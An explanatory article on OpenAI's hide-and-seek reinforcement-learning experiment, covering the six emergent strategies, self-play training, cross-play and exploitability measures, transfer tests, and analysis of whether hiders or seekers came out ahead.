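# Hide-and-seek between learning agents: the strategies that emerge and whether hiders or seekers come out ahead

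## What it means for hiders or seekers to be ahead

In hide-and-seek experiments with learning agents, two teams of simulated characters start without any strategy and become good at the game by playing each other. The best-known experiment, from the AI company OpenAI, is described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Its arena had walls, rooms and loose objects that either team could move or lock in place. Hiders scored by staying out of the seekers' line of sight, and seekers scored by keeping a hider in view. Neither team earned points for touching the objects, but the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders then learned to counter the ramps. Up to six strategies and counter-strategies emerged in this way. According to OpenAI, the researchers had not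 known that their environment supported some of them.

"Ahead" can mean several things, and which team came out ahead depends on the meaning chosen. The usual measure of progress in machine learning is of little help with any of them.

### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The agent's policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. An episode is one complete round of the task. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026), for example, treats a single rally of simulated badminton as one episode. An episode of OpenAI's game opens with a preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. After that, the hiders receive +1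 while all of them are hidden and −1 while a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the reverse.

An agent that trains against a fixed opponent soon stops learning from it. The common solution is self-play, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) define in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The opponent then improves along with the learner and stays close to its level. In games with two different roles, such as hiding and seeking, both sides train at once, each against current or stored versions of the other.

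Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind coined the word autocurriculum in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019) for a sequence of challenges that learners can generate for one another by adapting. They explain the idea with a solitaire version of the board game Go, in which a single player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing more to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, produces Go, which has occupied people for millennia because each player's discoveries change the problem the other has to solve. In hide-and-seek, once the hiders build a shelter that works, the seekers have to learn how to get into it, and no designer has to write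 that new task.

Nothing guarantees that the new tasks are harder than the old ones, or even that they are new. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, so two players who keep adapting to each other will repeat the same moves forever. Something similar happens when a policy loses its ability to beat opponents it no longer meets, which researchers call forgetting. As Leibo and colleagues point out, an old strategy can then work again, and training repeats itself. This cycling is the main reason to be suspicious when a long run of training looks like progress.

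### Why the reward curve stays flat

In most of machine learning, one plots the reward against training time and looks for a rising line. Hide-and-seek defeats this method because it is a zero-sum game: one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Whenever the hiders receive +1 the seekers receive −1. (OpenAI also penalised agents that strayed too far outside the play area, which is a small exception to the rule.)

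Suppose that early in training the hiders are out of sight half the time, so their average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If both teams then become much better by the same amount, the hiders are still out of sight half the time and their average reward is still 0, just as it would be if neither team had learned anything. Baker and colleagues note that the reward alone in their experiment cannot distinguish teams that improve evenly from teams that have stagnated, and that a team can acquire a new skill without any change in its reward.

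In *PyTAG* (2024), a framework for training agents on tabletop games, the win rate under self-play stayed close to 50% throughout training in most games, including the card game Exploding Kittens. In noughts and crosses it dropped to nearly zero as the agents got better, because competent players draw.

The remedy is to save copies of both policies at intervals and play every saved hider against every saved seeker, which produces a cross-play table. The numbers below are invented, and each is the percentage of time the hiders stay out of sight.

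| | Seekers, version 1 | Seekers, version 2 | Seekers, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiders, version 1** | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| **Hiders, version 2** | 75 | 50 | 30 |
| **Hiders, version 3** | 90 | 35 | 50 |

The reward curve shows only the diagonal, where each version plays its contemporary, so it stays flat at 50 even though both sides have improved a great deal. Version 3 of the hiders stays hidden from version 1 of the seekers 90% of the time, while version 1 of the hiders stays hidden from version 3 of the seekers only 10% of the time. If training had achieved nothing, all nine cells would be 50 and the reward curve would look the same.

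In one exception to the pattern, version 3 of the hiders does worse against version 2 of the seekers (35) than version 2 of the hiders did (50). The hiders lost an effective response to those seekers between versions. Dropping an old strategy does not always make a policy worse, though. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, rediscovered several of the corner sequences that human experts use and later abandoned some of them. Leibo and colleagues suggest that it presumably did so because those sequences were inferior. To tell these cases apart, one needs the off-diagonal cells, which show whether the newer policy still beats older opponents.

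Real tables have the same features with more noise. Ding saved 30 versions of a badminton policy and played 200 rallies for each cell, so a result near 50% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but not in some parts of the table, and Ding warns that a policy can improve against its current opponents while getting worse against an older style. In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built similar tables for a chase between two drones, which is much closer to hide-and-seek than badminton is. Each cell gives the share of time that one saved pursuer keeps one saved evader inside its cone of vision.

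When both players have the same job, a policy that plays itself wins 50% of the time by construction, as *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) notes of its own tables. Every entry on the diagonal is then 50, and it makes no sense to ask which side the game favours. Hiders and seekers have different jobs, so their diagonal can show that one side is ahead. If hiders won 80% of games throughout, the diagonal would read 80, 80, 80, and the curve would be just as flat, but at +0.6 instead of 0.

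A common shortcut is to reduce the table to one rating per policy. *ELO Rating System*, a page in the manual for the Unity game engine, recommends the Elo ratings used in chess because reward depends entirely on the opponent's skill. A player rated 2100 should beat one rated 1800 about 85% of the time. Ratings do show progress that the diagonal doesn't. But they place all policies on a single scale, on which A must beat C if A beats B and B beats C, so they can't show the odd cell in the table above.

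### Three senses of "ahead"

In the simplest sense, a side is ahead if it is winning against its current opponent. This is the last cell on the diagonal, and what a spectator would see at any moment of training. This lead can change quickly, because a team that has just found a trick wins only until the other team learns to counter it. The lead then reflects which team adapted last more than any advantage in hiding or seeking.

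A more robust claim is that a side does well against a wide range of opponents, including old ones and ones it has never met. In the invented table, version 3 of the hiders stays out of sight (90 + 35 + 50) / 3 = 58% of the time across all the seekers, while version 3 of the seekers has a hider in view (90 + 70 + 50) / 3 = 70% of the time across all the hiders. The two are even when they play each other, but the seekers have the better average. These averages depend on which opponents are in the table. Adding three near-copies of the weak first seekers would raise the hiders' average to 74%, above the seekers' 70%, without changing how anybody plays. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, raise the same objection to rankings from match results in general.

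Their alternative is to ask how badly a policy can do. Freeze the policy, so that it no longer learns, and train a new opponent whose only purpose is to beat it. What this opponent gains, compared with the result under perfect play on both sides, is the policy's exploitability. Write v(h, s) for the share of time that hider policy h stays hidden from seeker policy s, and v* for the share under perfect play. For a frozen hider policy H and a frozen seeker policy S, the two shortfalls are:

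- for the hiders, v* − min v(H, s), taken over all possible seekers s;
- for the seekers, max v(h, S) − v*, taken over all possible hiders h.

In practice v* is almost never known, but adding the two lines cancels it, so the sum can be measured without it. Timbers and colleagues define the exploitability of the pair as half of that sum. Suppose a seeker trained to beat version 3 of the hiders holds them to 15%, and a hider trained to beat version 3 of the seekers gets 65%. The sum is 50 points. If the two trained opponents were the best possible, v* would lie between 15% and 65%. They rarely are, so the true range may be wider.

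An agent can do well against familiar opponents and still be highly exploitable. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent by a standard method on Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, and found it slightly more exploitable than a player that chose its moves at random. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones, a weakness that remained after an enormous amount of self-play. Human amateurs beat this opponent easily. So KataGo was far ahead of the humans, the humans were ahead of the opponent, and the opponent was ahead of KataGo.

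More recent work on a smaller game is somewhat more encouraging. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes the same kind of test on Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. Opponents trained specifically to beat Solly earned about 1.0 units per round against a version from early in training and about 0.25 against much later ones, out of a maximum of 2. A better-trained opponent might have earned more, so 0.25 is a lower bound on Solly's exploitability. Exploitability also doesn't show how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues observe that a fine chess player who loses to one very clever line is as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They therefore suggest also looking at how much training it takes to find the exploit.

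Finally, the rules themselves can favour a side. A two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a value, v* in the formulas above, which is the average score each side can guarantee by playing perfectly, whatever the other does. In an arena with no walls or objects, where the seekers can see everything, the hiders lose however clever they are. If the hiders instead have a room with one door, a box that blocks it, a lock that the seekers cannot open, and enough time before the seekers start to move, they win once they learn to use the box. Until then they lose, even though the rules favour them.

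The main difficulty in interpreting these experiments is the gap between what the rules allow and what the agents have found. One side can lead for a very long stretch of training only because the other has not yet found a counter-strategy that was available from the start. Researchers can calculate the exact value of small games, but not of large ones such as Go, which has roughly 10^170 positions, or a physics simulator with movable boxes, which is no easier. For large games, they have to infer the value from long training, cross-play between many agents, and opponents trained to beat a particular agent, and the inference can be wrong.

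### Two senses of "improve"

Agents can improve by making better use of the abilities they already have. All the learning in Ding's badminton game is of this type, since the players' top speed stays at 5 metres per second from the first version to the last. They learn where to hit the shuttle and where to go afterwards. To test how much this positioning matters, Ding sent late versions back towards the centre of the court after each shot, instead of to the spot they had learned to choose. This change alone lowered their rating from about 1683 to about 1429, a gap at which the better player wins roughly four rallies in five.

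Agents can also become able to do things they previously couldn't, such as use a tool, move faster, or have more time to prepare. Leibo and colleagues use the word "innovation" only for an addition to what an agent can reliably do, not for the refinement of an existing behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that a rising rating doesn't show whether agents have adapted in a new way or refined an old skill. Finding out requires watching the behaviour or testing for the skill directly.

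When the seekers learn to climb a ramp that was in the arena all along, their play moves closer to the value of the game, but that value doesn't change, because the ramp was always part of the game. Learning to use it can change who wins the current match without changing the long-run advantage set by the rules. If the experimenter makes the seekers faster or lengthens the hiders' preparation phase, the game itself changes, and its value can change too.

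## OpenAI's hide-and-seek game and its six phases

### The rules

Baker and six colleagues built their arena in a physics simulator, a program that calculates how solid objects move, collide and block one another. In the version that *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes, each team has one to three agents, and the teams can be uneven. The arena holds three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms that agents cannot move. The simulator generates a new arena for every episode, varying the team sizes, the number of boxes, and the positions of the objects and walls. A hider would gain little from memorising one good hiding place, so it has to learn to make one out of whatever is nearby.

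The agents have simple round bodies. At every step, an agent can move, turn, grab an object and lock an object, all at once. Grabbing attaches the nearest object to the agent until the agent lets go. Locking fixes an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it. Both actions work only at short range.

Because only the team that locked an object can unlock it, the preparation phase is valuable to the hiders. They can act while the seekers cannot, so they have first claim on every object in the arena. A box they lock during this phase stays in place for the rest of the episode unless they unlock it. Agents can still stand on a locked box or walk up a locked ramp, though, and the seekers eventually made use of this.

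Each agent gets a list of the positions and velocities of the other agents and objects, and the sizes of the boxes, instead of camera images. The list leaves out anything behind a wall or outside a 135-degree cone in front of the agent. Each agent also has 30 sensors spaced evenly around its body that measure the distance to the nearest surface in each direction, including behind it.

An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 40% (96 steps) is the preparation phase, and the remaining 144 steps are scored. At each scored step, every member of a team receives the same reward, +1 or −1, so a hider that is seen lowers its teammates' scores as much as its own. If all the hiders are out of sight for 100 of the 144 steps and a seeker sees at least one of them in the other 44, every hider finishes with 100 − 44 = +56 and every seeker with −56. An agent that strays too far outside the play area receives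 −10, which stops the hiders from running away.

### How the agents trained

Every agent, hider or seeker, runs on a copy of the same neural network. The copies share their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but each receives only its own agent's observations and keeps its own memory of the episode. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own parameters instead, all six phases still appeared, but the agents needed more episodes to reach them.

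Training repeats the same loop many thousands of times:

1. The agents play episodes in a large number of simulated arenas with the current network. They choose their actions partly at random, so they sometimes try something new.
2. A second network, the critic, estimates at each step how much reward an agent will collect from that point on.
3. The training program compares what happened after each action with what the critic had expected.
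4. The program makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and actions that turned out worse less likely. The critic learns to predict more accurately, and the loop starts again.

The comparison in step 3 produces a number called the advantage. In its simplest form it is

advantage = reward now + γ × (critic's estimate for the next moment) − (critic's estimate for this moment),

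where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for a little less than immediate ones. Suppose a hider drags a box into a doorway during preparation. It earns nothing, since nobody scores yet, but the critic's estimate of the hider's future reward rises from 20 to 35. With γ = 0.998, the advantage is 0 + 0.998 × 35 − 20, or about 15, and the hider becomes more likely to do the same again. This is how agents can learn to prepare during 96 steps in which they receive no reward at all. It also explains why building is hard to learn at first, because a critic that has never met a closed shelter has no reason to expect more reward when a box moves towards a door.

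The algorithm for step 4 is proximal policy optimisation, a standard method in reinforcement learning that limits how far a policy can change in one update. Let ρ be the probability that the new policy gives to an action divided by the probability that the old policy gave it, and let A be the advantage. The algorithm maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With the common choice ε = 0.2, if the old policy locked the box in a given situation 10% of the time and locking turned out well, the update has a reason to raise that figure to 12% but no reason to go higher. Further increases have to wait for new episodes played with the new policy. This caution is particularly useful in self-play, since a sudden change in one team's behaviour also changes the problem that the other team is trying to solve.

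The number of objects varies from episode to episode, so the network must handle lists of different lengths. It first converts each object into a set of numbers, using the same conversion for all boxes. It then uses attention, the mechanism at the centre of today's language models, to relate boxes, ramps and agents to one another, much as a language model relates the words of a text. This lets the network distinguish a ramp beside a shelter from one in a far corner, which calls for a different response. As OpenAI explains, the network leaves out any object that the agent can't see, and the order of the objects on the list makes no difference.

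Unlike the policy, the critic receives the complete state of the arena, including agents and objects that its own agent can't see. If a hider crouches behind a wall while a seeker approaches from the other side, the critic can lower its estimate before the hider could know about the danger. This makes the feedback more accurate, because the critic is less likely to treat bad luck as a bad decision. The critic only affects how the policy changes in training, and during an episode each agent acts on its own observations and memory.

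None of these techniques was new in 2019. OpenAI reused the algorithms and computing infrastructure from OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2, and Dactyl, a robotic hand. The scale of training was unusual, though. In one test, the standard setup needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach the fourth phase, in which agents learn to defend against ramps. This took 34 hours at roughly 260,000 simulated steps per second. The policy had about 1.6 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have, and learned from 64,000 samples in each update.

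With batches of 32,000 samples per update, the agents needed about as many episodes to reach the fourth phase as with larger batches, but much more time. With 16,000 or 8,000, they never reached it within the number of episodes that OpenAI allowed. An experiment that produces only chasing and simple shelters may therefore be too small to reveal the other strategies that the rules permit.

### Chasing, forts and ramps

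Baker and colleagues give the approximate timing of the phases in episodes played, averaged over three training runs. The timing of the last phase comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Phase | Team that finds something new | New behaviour | Episodes played when it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chasing | Both | Seekers follow hiders, and hiders run away | From early in training |
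| 2. Forts | Hiders | Close off a space with boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3. Ramps | Seekers | Climb over the walls of the fort | About 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders | Remove and lock the ramps before building | About 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers | Ride on a box to the fort | About 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders | Lock every box before building | About 458 million |

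These episode counts are approximate. In the speed test above, ramp defence appeared at 132.3 million episodes, compared with about 110 million in the account of the phases. Quanta also puts surfing at almost 390 million, slightly later than Baker and colleagues do.

In the first phase, which lasts for millions of episodes, the agents don't use the objects. Seekers score when they face a hider, so they learn to turn towards hiders and follow them. The hiders learn to move away and get behind walls.

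The hiders then learn to build shelters. They push boxes into doorways, against walls or against one another to enclose the whole team, and lock the boxes so that the seekers can't drag them away. A finished shelter can protect the hiders for all 144 scored steps if they complete it within about 96 steps.

After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump over the wall. Both ramps had been in the arena since the first episode, but while the hiders were still running around in the open, climbing one only slowed a seeker down. Ramps became useful to the seekers only once the hiders built forts, which makes this the clearest example of an autocurriculum in the experiment.

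Getting into a fort also takes many steps. A seeker has to find a ramp, grab it, bring it to the wall with the slope facing the right way, let go and climb up, and it collects most of the reward only at the end. A policy that explores partly at random will rarely complete this sequence by accident, which is probably a large part of why ramp use took three times as long to appear as forts did.

The hiders needed only about 10 million episodes to respond. They began the preparation phase by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where they meant to build, and locking them there. In some episodes they took the ramps into the fort instead. They probably adapted quickly because they already knew how to drag and lock objects and had only to apply those skills to the ramps. Moving the two ramps left them less time to build a shelter, since they had to do both during the preparation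 phase.

Baker and colleagues thought no new strategies would emerge after this, because ramps seemed to be the only way over a wall and the seekers could no longer move them.

### Box surfing

The seekers found no new strategy for roughly the next 270 million episodes, then learned to use the locked ramps. A seeker drags an unlocked box next to a ramp that the hiders have put at the edge of the play area. It climbs the ramp and steps onto the box, which is too tall to climb from the ground. It then grabs the box and moves, which slides the box along the floor with the seeker on top. It rides to the shelter, where it is high enough to look over the walls and get in.

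Nobody could do this with a real box. A person standing on a crate can pull at its edges, but the crate pulls back with an equal force and the two cancel. To move, the person would have to push against something outside, such as the ground or a wall. In the game, the move action applies an external force directly to the agent's body, even when the agent is off the ground. Since a grabbed box is attached to the agent, the force moves both of them. The pair accelerates at (F − R)/(m + M), where F is the force, R is the friction between the box and the floor, and m and M are the masses of the agent and the box.

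Two simplifications made surfing possible. The designers let agents move by applying a force to themselves, which is much easier to simulate than legs or wheels, and they didn't stop an agent from grabbing a box it was standing on. These choices are harmless while agents stay on the ground, but together they let an agent ride a box, which the designers had not planned. Surfing also required a ramp next to open ground and an unlocked box, and the hiders' ramp defence provided both.

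Baker told Quanta Magazine that surfing had surprised the team, which had expected running, chasing and forts. In the same article, Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI company Nnaisense, asked why anybody should be surprised after the strategies that learning agents had found in Dota 2 and StarCraft, and said he saw "no groundbreaking methods here". He was right about the methods, but surfing is interesting because it revealed a difference between the rules people believed they had written and the rules the simulator enforced.

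Hiders learned to lock all the boxes they didn't need before building their shelter, which stopped surfing from working. A seeker could still climb a ramp but had no box to ride. Going by the table, this response took about 78 million episodes, compared with 10 million for the ramp defence. The hiders again had the necessary skill, but this defence is harder. They may have to lock as many as nine boxes, some of them far from the building site, and can lose if they leave even one free. Locking the boxes also helps only against seekers that surf, and seekers that had just learned to surf would not have done it reliably.

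### Objects and teamwork

Since you can't tell from the reward which phase the agents are in, Baker and colleagues recorded how far the agents moved boxes and ramps, and how many of each were locked, at the end of preparation and at the end of the episode. When the hiders start to build forts, they move and lock many more boxes during preparation. When the seekers learn to climb, the ramps move further after preparation ends. In the ramp defence, the hiders lock ramps during preparation, and in the surf defence, they lock even more boxes than before.

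These numbers are good evidence that the strategies were systematic and that a few striking videos hadn't given a misleading picture, but they don't measure skill in general. OpenAI points out that the total distance a box travels doesn't show its direction, so a hider dragging a box to a doorway can look the same as one pushing it around at random. Researchers also need to know what to look for before they can count it. Someone who had not yet seen surfing would have had no particular reason to record whether a seeker was standing on a moving box.

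The hiders also divided the work among themselves. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than single hiders did, and teams of three locked 36% more, so the average number of boxes per hider fell as teams grew. If a lone hider locked four boxes on average, each hider would lock 2.5 in a team of two and about 1.8 in a team of three.

This pattern could have several causes. An arena with only three boxes leaves little for a third hider to do, hiders who go for the same box get in each other's way, and a larger team can need a larger shelter. The figures show that hiders in a team shared some of the labour, but not how well they planned this, since two agents that each locked whichever box was closest would produce some of the same effect.

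The agents could not send each other messages. Any coordination came from seeing what teammates were doing, from running on the same network, and from the reward that teammates shared. The shared network may have made coordination easier, because a hider's teammate would respond to a situation much as the hider would.

### Competition compared with curiosity

Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether agents in the same arena would have learned to use the objects without competing. They compared the game with intrinsic motivation, a family of methods that reward an agent for finding something new instead of for completing a task. Researchers often describe such agents as curious.

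In the simplest version, count-based exploration, the program counts how often an agent has been in each state (a description of the situation). The agent receives a bonus that shrinks as the count rises, usually in proportion to 1/√N for the Nth visit. A first visit would earn 1, a fourth 0.5 and a hundredth 0.1, so an agent that has seen everything in one corner gains more by going somewhere else. Baker and colleagues started the agents and objects in one quarter of the arena, instead of scattering them across it, to make sure there was something to explore.

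The results depended on what the state description included. When it included only the boxes' positions on the floor, the curious agent moved around and moved boxes a great deal. Box movement fell when the researchers added the boxes' rotation and speed, and it was lower still when they used one to three agents and included everything that agents in the hide-and-seek game observe.

As a rough calculation, a floor divided into 100 squares gives one box 100 possible positions and three boxes a million combinations of positions. If each box can also face eight directions and have 25 combinations of speed along the two axes, it has 20,000 possible states, and three boxes have eight trillion combinations. Even after an agent has played for a very long time, almost every moment is new. A slight nudge to one box brings about as much reward as carrying it across the arena, so the agent has little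 reason to do anything difficult.

Baker and colleagues also tested random network distillation, a method designed for situations with too many states to count. One network has fixed random parameters, and a second learns to predict its output. The prediction error is larger in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones, so it can serve as the bonus. In the full game, the method did slightly better than counting.

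According to OpenAI, the curious agents moved objects "in a seemingly undirected fashion", while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. The researchers conclude that competition may be a better way to produce skills that people find meaningful as environments become more complicated. Count-based curiosity requires somebody to decide in advance which parts of the world are interesting, whereas in hide-and-seek the opponent's behavior determines what is worth doing.

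The comparison is fair as far as it goes, but there are two reasons for caution. Movement is only a proxy for useful behaviour, as the researchers acknowledge about their object counts. The designers also gave the agents plenty of guidance by choosing a game in which walls matter, supplying ramps of the right height and boxes that block doorways, and giving the hiders time to build. Competition led the agents to move boxes without anyone telling them it was interesting, but this depended on an arena built so that moving boxes helped.

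### Five tests of what the agents had learned

An agent that builds shelters may have learned something general about objects or just one routine that works in one game, and its behaviour looks the same either way. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, raised with Quanta Magazine the question of whether such work produces agents that fit one niche or agents that can solve problems they have never encountered.

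Baker and colleagues designed five tests with the same kinds of bodies, objects and actions as the game. They compared three starting points: a network that had played hide-and-seek, a network trained by count-based curiosity, and a network with random parameters. For four of the tests, they replaced each network's last layer and then trained the network on the new task, so that it could learn new responses while keeping what the earlier layers had learned. They expected a network that already had relevant skills to learn faster or end up better. For the fifth test, Object Counting, they kept the network fixed and trained only a small addition that read the answer out of its memory.

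| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for the hide-and-seek network |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes move left or right behind a wall, and keep track of how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curiosity network |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order that it has to discover, using ramps to get into the rooms | Slightly better than both others |
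| Construction From Blueprint | Place a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder, using eight boxes | Same final score as the random network, but slightly slower to learn |

The network that had played hide-and-seek did modestly better on three of the five tests. In the last test, the agents had to build a shelter around a cylinder. Hiders had spent hundreds of millions of episodes building shelters around themselves, but this experience did not help. OpenAI concludes that the agents had learned to position boxes precisely but could not use this skill in another setting after a small amount of additional training.

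The researchers' explanation is that the skills were entangled. The hide-and-seek network doesn't represent how to push a box to a spot separately from the reasons for doing so in the game, such as the presence of seekers, the time left before they can move, and the positions of teammates. Training on a new task changes the shared parameters, so it can't easily change the reasons while keeping the pushing skill. Baker and colleagues suspect that the gains on three of the tests came instead from features, which are useful ways of representing where objects and walls are. These are easier to carry over than a complete sequence of actions.

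They also ran the tests on copies of the network saved during each of the six phases. Performance on the navigation tasks, which rely on memory, improved as the agents progressed through the phases, but performance on the building tasks was unrelated to the phase. Agents in the surf-defence phase were far more sophisticated at hide-and-seek than agents in the chasing phase, but no better prepared to place boxes on marked sites. Reaching a new phase is therefore good evidence that agents have improved at the game, but only weak evidence that they have improved at anything else.

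Because the tests depend on further training, a poor result can mean either that the network lacks a skill or that the training method failed to bring it out. The researchers favour the second explanation but cannot rule out the first. OpenAI's code release, *multi-agent-emergence-environments*, includes the game, the four tests other than Object Counting, and some saved policies, so others can investigate further.

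Later work gives some support to the idea that entanglement was the obstacle. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) divided each agent's policy in two and trained both parts together by self-play. The first part sees the whole game and, every ten steps, picks one of five or six numbered skills. The second part turns the chosen skill into movements. It sees only the agent's own body, so it can't make a skill depend on what the opponent is doing. An additional reward encourages the second part to make the skills different enough that a separate network can tell from the body's state which one is in use.

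The agents played four simple contests with simulated robots, including sumo wrestling between four-legged machines and boxing between humanoids. In sumo, four people played five games each against the final policy and won two of the 20. After training, Rho and colleagues removed the part that chose the skills and assigned each skill to a keyboard key. People could then steer the robots through a maze and push a cube. Neither task had been part of the games, and the robots needed no further training.

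This is the kind of reuse that the hide-and-seek agents failed to show. However, the human players decided which skill to use and when. The result shows that movements learned in competition can be separated from the strategy that produced them. It does not show whether an agent could reuse them on its own, which is closer to what OpenAI's tests required.

Language models trained by self-play on simple games have also improved at other games. In *MARSHAL* (2025), a model trained on noughts and crosses also improved at the harder game Connect Four and at a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. The specialists in *SPIRAL* (2025), each trained by self-play on a single zero-sum game, did well on unfamiliar games that required similar skills. A language model has already read about games, planning and opponents before its first match, so self-play may be bringing out and improving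 abilities it already had. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, began with random parameters and learned only from playing in the arena.

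## Which side was ahead in the OpenAI game, and why

Neither team clearly won the OpenAI game. For about three quarters of the training run, the most recent new strategy was the hiders', yet their reward was falling when the run ended. The balance also depended on design choices, such as how much data the agents learned from at each update and whether the arena had a boundary.

### What a reward of +50 means

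Baker and colleagues plot each team's reward over 500 million episodes, on an axis that runs from −50 to +50. To interpret these numbers, suppose that the plot shows the total reward an agent collects in one episode. An episode has 144 scored steps. If all the hiders are out of sight for a share f of them, each hider receives +1 on 144f steps and −1 on the other 144(1 − f), so its total is

144f − 144(1 − f) = 144(2f − 1).

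The seekers' total is the same number with the opposite sign. A hider total of +50 means f = 0.5 + 50/288, or about 67%, so all the hiders are out of sight for 97 steps and a seeker sees at least one of them for the other 47. A hider total of −50 means they are out of sight about 33% of the time.

The plot must show some kind of sum, since an average per step would stay between −1 and +1. If it adds up the rewards of a whole team, +50 for two hiders would be +25 each, and f would be only about 59%. The penalty for leaving the play area also lowers a hider's total, even if no seeker has seen that hider.

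If the plot does show episode totals, which can reach at most +144, a curve that stays between −50 and +50 means that each team earned positive reward at least about a third of the time. On average, no discovery brought either team close to a complete victory.

That average mixes nine match-ups, however, because each episode has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lone hider stays out of sight 40% of the time, a pair 55% and a team of three 70%, and that the three team sizes are equally common. The average is then 55%, which gives a total of about +14, so the hiders seem to be slightly ahead. But lone hiders are losing, with an average total of about −29, while teams of three are winning with about +58.

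### Which team each discovery helped

Baker and colleagues report reward as a curve averaged over three training runs, rather than as one number per phase. We can still infer something about the direction of each swing from how the agents learn. Training reinforces actions that do better than expected, so a complicated routine such as carrying a ramp to a fort becomes common only if it increases reward against the current opponents. Each discovery therefore helped the team that made it, at least compared with how that team would have done without it.

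The table uses the episode counts given earlier for each phase and the 500 million episodes of the plotted run.

| Phase | Approximate length (episodes) | Team with the latest discovery | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing | 25 million | Neither | Both teams improve at once |
| Forts | 75 million | Hiders | A closed shelter can block the seekers' view for all 144 scored steps |
| Ramps | 10 million | Seekers | Walls no longer protect the hiders |
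| Ramp defence | 270 million | Hiders | Shelters work again |
| Box surfing | 78 million | Seekers | Walls fail again wherever a box is free |
| Surf defence | 42 million, until the end of the plot | Hiders | Helps, but the hiders' reward keeps falling |

By this count, the hiders had made the latest discovery for 387 million episodes, or 77% of the run, and the seekers for 88 million, or 18%. The hiders also responded faster because they could mostly reuse skills they already had.

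At a random moment in the experiment, the hiders would probably have been ahead. This is evidence about how hard each side's strategies are to discover, but only weak evidence about which side the rules favour. The seekers' two strategies were available from the first episode, and the hiders would have had no defence against a seeker that knew them from the start.

The timing is also too uncertain to tell which side was ahead at a given moment. The two counts given earlier for ramp defence, about 110 million and 132.3 million episodes, differ by more than twice the length of the ramp phase. At 120 million episodes, the seekers would still be climbing into forts by the later count, while the hiders would already have locked the ramps by the earlier one. The runs may have progressed at different speeds, or the researchers may have used a different criterion for when a phase begins.

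### Why the hiders' reward kept falling

Baker and colleagues point out in a footnote that the hiders' reward still goes down after they discover surf defence. They think the likely reason is that teams of one or two hiders often don't have time to lock all the boxes. The reward curve therefore doesn't support the claim in *Ready or Not*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, that the hiders' final strategy is unbeatable.

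A new skill can help a team even while its reward falls. Suppose the hiders' total reward averaged +10 before the seekers learned to surf. If surfing would bring it down to −30 against hiders who ignored it, and hiders who lock boxes get −10, then locking gains the hiders 20 points but still leaves them 20 points worse off than before. Their reward could also keep falling as the seekers get better at surfing and more of them do it in more arenas.

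The explanation based on time is plausible, given how much the hiders have to do in the 96 steps before the seekers can move. The largest arenas have nine boxes and two ramps, so a lone hider who wants to lock everything has fewer than nine steps to reach, face and lock each object. In the smallest arenas, three hiders share three boxes and two ramps, which is fewer than two objects each. The same network has to handle both extremes, and the workload per hider is more than six times as high in the largest arenas.

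The hiders were already short of time when they only had ramps to deal with. According to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2019), two hiders often couldn't both go looking for ramps, so one prepared the fort while the other dealt with the ramps. To defend against surfing, they also had to deal with up to nine boxes in the same 96 steps.

The teamwork figures also suggest that locking most of the boxes may achieve very little, since a seeker needs only one free box to surf. If three hiders could lock all nine boxes in a large arena, the ratios given earlier (a pair locks 25% more than a lone hider, and three lock 36% more) imply that a lone hider would lock about 6.6 and a pair about 8.3. A lone hider would leave two or three boxes free, and a pair would often leave one.

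The explanation is still a conjecture, as the word "likely" in the footnote indicates. Plotting the reward separately for each team size would test it. If it is right, the reward of three-hider teams should recover after surf defence appears, and most of the decline should come from the smaller teams. If their reward also declines, the cause is something else, such as seekers reaching a box before the hiders can lock it.

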